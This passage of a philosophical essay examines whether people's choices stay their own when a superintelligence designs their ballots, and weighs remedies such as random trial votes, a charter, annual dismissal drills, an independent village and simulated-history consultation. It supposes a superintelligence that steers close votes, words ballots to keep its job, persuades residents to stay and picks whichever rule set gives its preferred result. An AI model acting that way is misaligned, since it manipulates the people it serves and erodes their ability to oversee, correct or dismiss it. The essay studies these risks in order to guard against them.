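Schmidt defends his transparency test by comparing nudges with other policies. Few people understand the rules on car safety, the approval of new drugs or European farm subsidies, and most nudges are simpler. The comparison is fair for a cafeteria, but some outsiders, such as a pharmacologist who works for a patients' group, understand those rules well enough to challenge them. A superintelligence might choose a ballot for reasons that no human could assess, and then even the most watchful person would fail the test. Schmidt concedes that even some framing by human architects may be hard to spot.

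*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to overrule a superintelligence would be worth little if people lacked the practical ability to use it. Independent central banks, by contrast, are acceptable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and sometimes do. The paper adds that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, which won't work if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

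That conclusion seems too strong, because institutions can still limit what a superintelligence can change. People can also control things they don't understand. A rider is weaker than her horse and may know nothing about its muscles, but she can see where it is taking her.

Residents are worse off than the rider in this respect, because they can't see that the library would have beaten the market on another ballot. The horse also had no part in choosing the rider's destination.

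The town could detect some of this influence without understanding how the superintelligence works. It could ask a few local people to write rival ballots, then hold a trial vote on each among 400 residents picked at random. Each trial would measure a plan's support to within about five percentage points. If the market won every trial, the official ballot's arrangement probably hadn't affected the result much. If the market won only on the official ballot, residents would know that the arrangement had mattered, even if nobody could explain why. The trials wouldn't show whether the superintelligence had intended this effect, and they would miss any influence on what residents wanted before they saw a ballot.

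### Who arranges the vote on arrangements

Suppose the town finds that the arrangement did matter, and votes on whether the superintelligence, the council or a panel of residents should write future ballots. Someone has to write the ballot for that vote too, and if the superintelligence does, it may find a wording that lets it keep the job. The town could first vote on who writes that ballot, but this earlier vote would have the same problem, and so would any vote held to solve it.

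This regress shows that people never choose without some arrangement, but it doesn't follow that the superintelligence makes every arrangement. If it doesn't arrange one of the votes in the series, residents can use that vote to end its control over the others. A vote on who writes the ballots may also be harder to steer than a vote on a building, because it comes up rarely enough for people to spend a month on it and they can think of the main options themselves.

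A second regress concerns who controls the people in control. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. If he is right, a town that can overrule a superintelligence can also persecute Bob. Pettit replies that a group may be able to act together only in ways it has a plan for. Drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no rules for attacking cyclists together. So a town could have a procedure for overruling its superintelligence and none for persecuting Bob. The residents might invent one later, but Pettit counts that possibility as a risk rather than domination.

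### Where the regress might stop

A town could fix its rules before the superintelligence arrives. Its charter could let any fifty residents put a plan on the ballot and use a public draw to decide the order. Sunstein counts constitutions as choice architecture too, since they influence people even where they don't compel them. So the charter wouldn't be neutral, but the superintelligence wouldn't have written it. But someone has to interpret it. Pettit expects judges to keep working out what people's basic liberties amount to, because the law states them only in general terms. If the charter requires "clear wording" and everyone asks the superintelligence which wording is clear, the superintelligence is writing the ballots again. A rule that anyone can apply, such as drawing lots, avoids this problem, but a charter made only of such rules may produce bad ballots.

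Inherited institutions look attractive because nobody designed them to steer today's vote, so the town might keep its old council. But this stops the regress only if the superintelligence can't alter the council. Ivanković and Moles showed with James's cafeteria that an architect who knows what an inherited arrangement does, and could change it, controls its effects by leaving it alone. If the superintelligence could alter the council but chooses not to, the council is in the same position as the slave of a kind master.

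The town might also keep the power to dismiss its architect, as the council can dismiss the clerk who writes its ballots. But that power can be useless even if everybody wants to use it. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that subjects keep a despot in power by obeying him and paying his taxes, so they could bring him down by stopping. Pettit calls this a fallacy. Each subject pays because he expects the others to pay, and they may have no plan for stopping that each can trust the others to follow. Residents who organised everything through the superintelligence could be unable to coordinate its dismissal for the same reason.

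To dismiss the superintelligence, residents would need a plan that worked without it, with a fixed date for the vote, a paper ballot whose wording is in the charter, and somebody who can switch the system off. They would also need another way to run the buses and the clinic. If dismissal meant a year without a clinic, residents would accept anything better than that, just as voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model approve any budget that beats the fallback. A town could keep the threat of dismissal credible by running its services without the superintelligence for one week every year. The week would be annoying, but residents would find out what they could no longer do for themselves.

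Finally, people could have somewhere to live outside the superintelligence's reach. Pettit thinks citizens should be able to stop their state from keeping them in the country, though he notes that other countries may not let them enter. Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. A village without a superintelligence would protect the people who moved there, and everyone else could see what people choose without one.

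Being able to leave gives people only limited control over the architect they leave behind. Schmidt makes this point about companies, which often can't tell which of their tactics drove customers away. A nudge that works well also keeps customers from leaving. A superintelligence might know exactly why people were leaving, but it could use that knowledge to persuade the rest to stay. Few residents would want to give up its medicine anyway. The village would also have to be somewhere the superintelligence couldn't reach, or it would stay independent only as long as the superintelligence allowed. Cutting the village off from the superintelligence's network and deliveries would help, but the superintelligence could still influence villagers through phone calls from their relatives in town.

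Dismissal seems the most promising of these, because it is the only one that lets residents act against an architect whose work they have come to dislike. But it depends on the others. The charter has to set the rules for the dismissal vote, and residents would find dismissal less frightening if there were a village that managed without a superintelligence.

### If people had wanted something else

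The best reply to the charge that the architect governs is that an outcome is partly people's own if it would have been different had they wanted something different. This reply doesn't require the regress to stop. The rider who lets her horse follow the usual path home is going home by her own choice, because she would have turned it if she had wanted to go elsewhere. Similarly, the town got a market but would have got a pool if enough residents had wanted one.

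As it stands, this reply also applies to the slave. If he had wanted to visit his brother, he would have gone, because his master lets him do whatever he wants. But his evening still depends on his master's permission. So the reply needs to add that people would get what they wanted even if the architect wanted something else. The rider meets this condition if she can turn a reluctant horse. The town meets it only if the superintelligence has to build the winning plan even when it prefers another.

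Bob's case shows that the reply needs another condition. A superintelligence could make sure that people never wanted a pool, and then truthfully say that it would have built one if they had. People's wishes can make an outcome theirs only if the architect didn't produce those wishes to get that outcome.

If both conditions hold, the residents do decide something. Suppose the pool and the library lose on every honest ballot, while the market, the flats and the park each win on some. The residents have ruled out two plans, but the superintelligence picked the market from the other three. If the residents had liked the flats slightly more, it might have needed a different ballot to get the market, and if they had liked them far more, no ballot would have worked. The outcome responds to large changes in what people want, but the superintelligence can cancel out small ones. It therefore decides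 the close votes and the questions on which people have no firm opinion, which could be most of the questions it brings them.

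## People consulted in simulated histories: a proposal to keep decisions their own

The superintelligence decides close votes because it can work out how residents would respond to every possible ballot and then choose which ballot to give them. A 2025 forum post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, proposes consulting all of a person's possible responses together instead of only the one that an architect brings about. The superintelligence would consider many lives the person might lead, discard those in which something distorts the person's judgment, and treat what the person decides in the others as their own decision. This works only if a decision remains someone's own even when a superintelligence predicts it and carries it out.

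### Being predicted and being steered

The author compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics. Everything people do already happens through physics, and someone who knew enough physics might predict it all. *Compatibilists* think people can be free anyway. In their view, a choice is mine if it comes from my own wishes and reasoning, even if physical causes produced them. Suppose a woman gives up smoking for her health. The state of her brain may have made this inevitable, but she would have kept smoking if she had cared less about her health. Removing the chain of causes wouldn't make her freer, because her decision would then depend less on her reasons and more on luck.

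People who reject compatibilism think that fixed causes take away freedom. If they are right, those causes had already taken it away before anyone thought of building a superintelligence, and a predictor makes no difference.

Prediction is more troubling when the predictor talks. Suppose a superintelligence tells three men how they will vote.

| | If told "market" | If told "library" | Predictions that would come true |
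|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn man | votes market | votes market | one |
| Contrary man | votes library | votes market | none |
| Deferential man | votes market | votes library | both |

*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, a forerunner from 2024, points out that a person can ignore even a formal proof of what he will do and so stop it from coming true, as a contrary person would. Someone who defers to any prediction makes it come true, so the superintelligence decides for him. The author accepts this, but says that deferring to such proofs is no way to live.

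Commenters replied that a superintelligence needn't announce anything. One compared it to a person boiling a kettle, who doesn't direct the molecules but still controls whether the water boils. Another imagined a superintelligence trying to help him find a wife by making a self-driving car bump into his when he and the other car's passenger are both looking for someone. He would call that help, like a friend seating two single people together at dinner.

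In the terms used here, compatibilism shows that people keep *influence* over a decision that someone else predicts, but a superintelligence can still have *control* over it. The comparison with physics also leaves out that physics has no goal of making the market win. The author's main reply to the commenters is that a person's response to one contrived input reveals very little about what he would do in general, and that extreme manipulation replaces him with somebody else. The proposal therefore looks at many histories.

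### Whether Ruth should live to three hundred

Ruth is seventy, and a superintelligence could give her a treatment that would let her live to three hundred. She will accept if the superintelligence asks her while her granddaughter is visiting and refuse if it asks on the anniversary of her husband's death, so it can determine her answer by choosing the day.

Under the proposal, the superintelligence would first consider all the lives Ruth might lead. In one she moves to the coast, in another she reads philosophy for ten years, and in a third she joins a sect that worships immortality. Her answer when consulted depends on what happens to her in each life, but the full list of lives and answers doesn't depend on which life she actually leads. The author compares a person to a computer program. What the program prints may depend on what someone types, but its code determines what it would print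 for any possible input.

The superintelligence would then discard the lives in which something turns Ruth into someone else. It would clearly have to discard a life in which a surgeon rewires her brain, and probably the one with the sect. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligence or brilliant swindler. In others, Ruth's thinking improves a little in harmless ways, and she has tools for learning how to decide.

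Finally, it would combine the decisions Ruth makes in these lives. If she accepts the treatment in 800 out of 1,000, that suggests that accepting is her own decision. The Ruths in these lives would also have most of the say over which lives count, which options those lives include and how to combine the decisions, so they might decide that 800 isn't enough.

The author concludes that a superintelligence can't make people unnecessary, however capable it is. To find out what Ruth would decide, it has to simulate her making the decision, and if it helps her too much, the answer is no longer hers. It could still ignore her, but the author argues that this wouldn't follow just from its being far more capable than she is.

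The treatment causes a difficulty, because somebody has to offer it to Ruth in lives without a superintelligence. Perhaps ordinary doctors discover it there, but that works less well for options that only a superintelligence could think of. If the superintelligence has to put those options into the histories itself, it is again deciding which options people have.

### What people would want if they knew more

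*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004), made an earlier, related proposal. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*, which is to have the diamond. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The superintelligence would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives pizza toppings as an example of something people's wishes might never agree on, and which an AI should therefore leave alone.

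Yudkowsky meant this as a first step. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might be for a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all, and the system would then replace itself or shut down.

Yudkowsky's method would correct Ruth's mistakes, such as a belief that she would be frail for 230 years, and ask what a wiser Ruth would want. The simulated histories need not make her wiser, and in some she only gets older. This keeps the answer closer to the woman who has to live with it, but it also keeps more of her errors. Yudkowsky recognised that a wish can be too far removed from the present person. He calls the difficulty of explaining it to her its *distance*, and thinks distant selves should find it easier to stop something than to start it. If a much wiser Ruth wants the treatment for reasons that Ruth can't follow, that is a weak reason to give it to her.

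Yudkowsky's proposal also differs in covering humanity as a whole, while the histories belong to one person. He refused to start from separate individual wishes, because someone would have to write the rules for how individuals affect each other, and people whose wishes counted only separately could never rewrite those rules. The town has this problem with its plot by the river. A set of histories for each resident might show which building each one wants, but the town would still need a way to combine their wishes, and a majority can prefer the first building to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The histories are better suited to Ruth's treatment, because it mostly concerns her.

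### Choosing the histories and adding them up

Somebody has to choose when Ruth's histories begin. If they begin today, the superintelligence may already have influenced her. If they begin when she was twenty, many will lead to a woman with a different husband and different friends, whose answer may be weak evidence of what Ruth wants. Bob's assistant needed a baseline for the same reason.

Somebody also has to decide how much influence is too much. A sect distorts judgment, but it is less clear whether a very persuasive doctor does. Suppose Ruth accepts the treatment in 550 of the remaining 1,000 lives and refuses it in 450. If the superintelligence finds a reason to discard 101 of the lives in which she accepts, refusal wins 450 to 449.

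Even counting the lives is hard. If each exchange in a conversation could go ten ways, a conversation of three exchanges has a thousand versions, and one of six has a million. If every version counts as a separate life, lives in which Ruth talks the treatment over at length will outnumber those in which she thinks about it quietly. Giving both kinds equal weight might be fairer, but then someone has to decide how to sort the lives into kinds.

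The author has a point that the collection as a whole doesn't depend on what actually happens to Ruth. But the collection includes both answers, and Ruth gets a decision only after somebody has selected and weighted the lives.

### Whether the answers settle down

The author would let the people in the histories answer these questions, and hopes that this leads to "some sort of fixpoint", a set of rules that people would still favour when those rules determine whom to ask.

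Suppose there are only two possible rules. One keeps the lives in which Ruth decides alone, and the other keeps those in which she talks to friends first. She accepts the treatment when she decides alone and refuses it after talking to friends. We ask the Ruths kept by each rule which rule they prefer.

- If both groups prefer the rule with friends, it is the only stable rule, wherever we start.
- If each group prefers the rule that kept it, both rules are stable, and the starting rule decides how long Ruth lives.
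- If the solitary Ruths are lonely and want friends, while the others feel pressured and want to be alone, neither rule is stable, and we go back and forth forever.

Adding more rules doesn't guarantee that exactly one will be stable. If there were many rules and each group picked its favourite at random, there would be no stable rule about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time, and several about 26% of the time. Real people wouldn't pick at random, and they may favour the kind of life they have led, which would make several stable rules more likely.

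Mixing the rules can produce a stable result where there was none. Suppose solitary lives get a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and lives with friends get 1 − *w*. In the third case, the solitary Ruths want *w* to be 0 and the others want it to be 1, so the weighted average of their wishes is 1 − *w*, which equals *w* only when both kinds of life get half the weight. But in the second case the average is *w* itself, so every weight is stable, and the result can be anything from complete acceptance to complete refusal.

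Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. You can't ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because you would first need a definition of "wiser". But you can start as you are, ask which definition you would choose if you knew more, and repeat until the answer stops changing. He allowed that different starting points might lead to different stable answers, and didn't much mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable if the aim is a good world, but the choice of starting point matters more if we want to know who decided. He also wrote that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

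When the simulated histories give different answers, the superintelligence could leave the question to the living Ruth. Arbital suggests something similar for a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. If what he would want after learning that his preferences are circular depends on how someone explains it, a helper could let him pick his own topping. But the superintelligence would still choose which day to ask Ruth. So the proposal helps least on close questions, where an architect has the most control.

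### The people inside the histories

To learn what Ruth would decide after forty years of thought, a superintelligence might have to simulate her in so much detail that the simulation was a person too. A thousand such histories would contain forty thousand years of life, with all the illnesses and bereavements, and would presumably end once the superintelligence had its answer. The discarded lives might be worse, because the superintelligence might have to simulate years in the sect just to find out whether they distorted her judgment.

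Yudkowsky thought simulations that fall short of being people might predict individuals less accurately but still work for predicting humanity as a whole. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. This doesn't help much with Ruth, whose decision concerns one person. A rough simulation also does less of the deciding that was supposed to make the answer hers, so more of the answer is the superintelligence's guess.

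The histories proposal suggests that a superintelligence might work out what people would do without knowing exactly how their minds work, much as a language model can understand computers without copying one. Nobody knows whether that would be accurate enough for a decision like Ruth's. The proposal also describes people who exist mainly inside such histories, with no other body. If simulated people can be us in that sense, creating a thousand Ruths just to ask them a question is harder to justify.

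### When the living person disagrees

Suppose Ruth accepts the treatment in 900 of her 1,000 simulated histories, but the living Ruth refuses it. If the superintelligence treats her anyway, it abandons formal deference and overrides her refusal, but if it always does what she says, the histories have no effect on its decision.

Ruth may also deny that the other 900 are her. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about humanity's future under AI, compares a copy that functions like him to a twin and says he doesn't care more about it than about copies of other people he knows. He was talking about restoring frozen brains, but Ruth could say much the same about 900 women who have had experiences she hasn't.

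Yudkowsky thought that when one person helps another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He didn't think it should when the helper is a genie or a superintelligence, which could grant a disastrous wish after its owner angrily ordered it to stop arguing. But he denied that extrapolated wishes have any moral authority over living people, and saw no obligation to change his own opinions to match them.

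The histories might work better as a warning than as a verdict. If Ruth comes to regret refusing in nearly all of them, the superintelligence could ask her to wait a month before it asks her again. Telling her why would influence her too, since people change their choices when they think an AI has predicted what they will choose. The superintelligence could instead keep the result to itself and arrange the conversation so that she accepts, but that would be ordinary steering, though towards something she would often have chosen.

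### Losing the skill of choosing

One commenter said the post missed the point because they expect a superintelligence to undermine free will when people defer to it instead of developing skills such as controlling their short-term urges. The author answered that the post addresses a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary in a world that keeps them around. The histories show that people still have to make their decisions. The author also thinks the histories would be enough for people to grow into something more capable, without the superintelligence getting in the way.

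This explains why choosing would still be necessary, but living people could lose the skill if all the choosing took place in simulations. Ruth would get the results without the practice, like the students who did better on schoolwork with ChatGPT and worse on exams without it. Her lack of practice could also affect the histories, because they start with her. If she has deferred to a superintelligence for thirty years, she will at first be bad at deciding in the simulated lives that don't have one. Forty years might be long enough to learn, but then the answer would come from a woman much more used to deciding than the living Ruth.

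The forerunner post contains a better reply to people who like deferring. Its author asks how a superintelligence could even know what you decide if you wait for it to tell you. The deferential voter, for example, would make either prediction come true without having decided anything himself.

Yudkowsky had a similar fear about his own proposal. If people always consulted their extrapolated volitions, they might one day be told, "the only answering procedure you know is asking your volition". He thought a superintelligence should give humanity emergency help and leave people to invent their own philosophies. A town following that advice would use the simulated histories only for rare and irreversible decisions. Residents would still make the other decisions themselves, and would make some of them badly.

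### What is left for the architect

Under the proposal, the superintelligence can no longer get the answer it wants by picking which day to ask Ruth. But it may still choose where the histories start, which ones count and how much weight each gets. If it can foresee the result of every reasonable set of rules, it can still act as the architect of people's choices by picking the set that leads to the result it prefers.

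On a mailing list, Yudkowsky denied that an AI working as he intended would be separate from the people it served, because humanity's extrapolated wishes would determine what its code should be. That may be true once such a system is running correctly, but somebody has to write the initial version that works out what those wishes are.

Requiring a superintelligence to use one set of rules for every decision can still reduce its control. Suppose there are 16 reasonable sets of rules and 100 yes-or-no decisions, and each set's answer to each decision is as random as a coin toss. If the superintelligence may pick a new set for each decision, it will almost certainly get the answer it wants on all 100. If it must use one set throughout, the best of the 16 will give the answer it wants on about 59, compared with 50 by chance. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries at defining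 what humanity wants. With three sets to choose from, the superintelligence would get the answer it wants on about 54.

This helps less if the superintelligence cares about only a few decisions. If it cares about four, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 16 sets will give it the outcome it wants on all four. As with the order of plans on a ballot, the town would do better to set the rules itself in advance. It could also appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, who can only accept or reject the result. He compares this to having an off switch but no steering wheel. The judge would still see the result as the superintelligence chose to present it.

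Residents would also have to trust that the superintelligence had consulted the histories honestly, or at all. They could test it by sending a few hundred people to live for a year in a village without one. Before they left, the superintelligence would write down and seal its predictions of what each person would decide there. If the predictions were right, residents would know that it could foresee such decisions a year ahead, but they would have much less reason to believe what it told them about Ruth after forty years.
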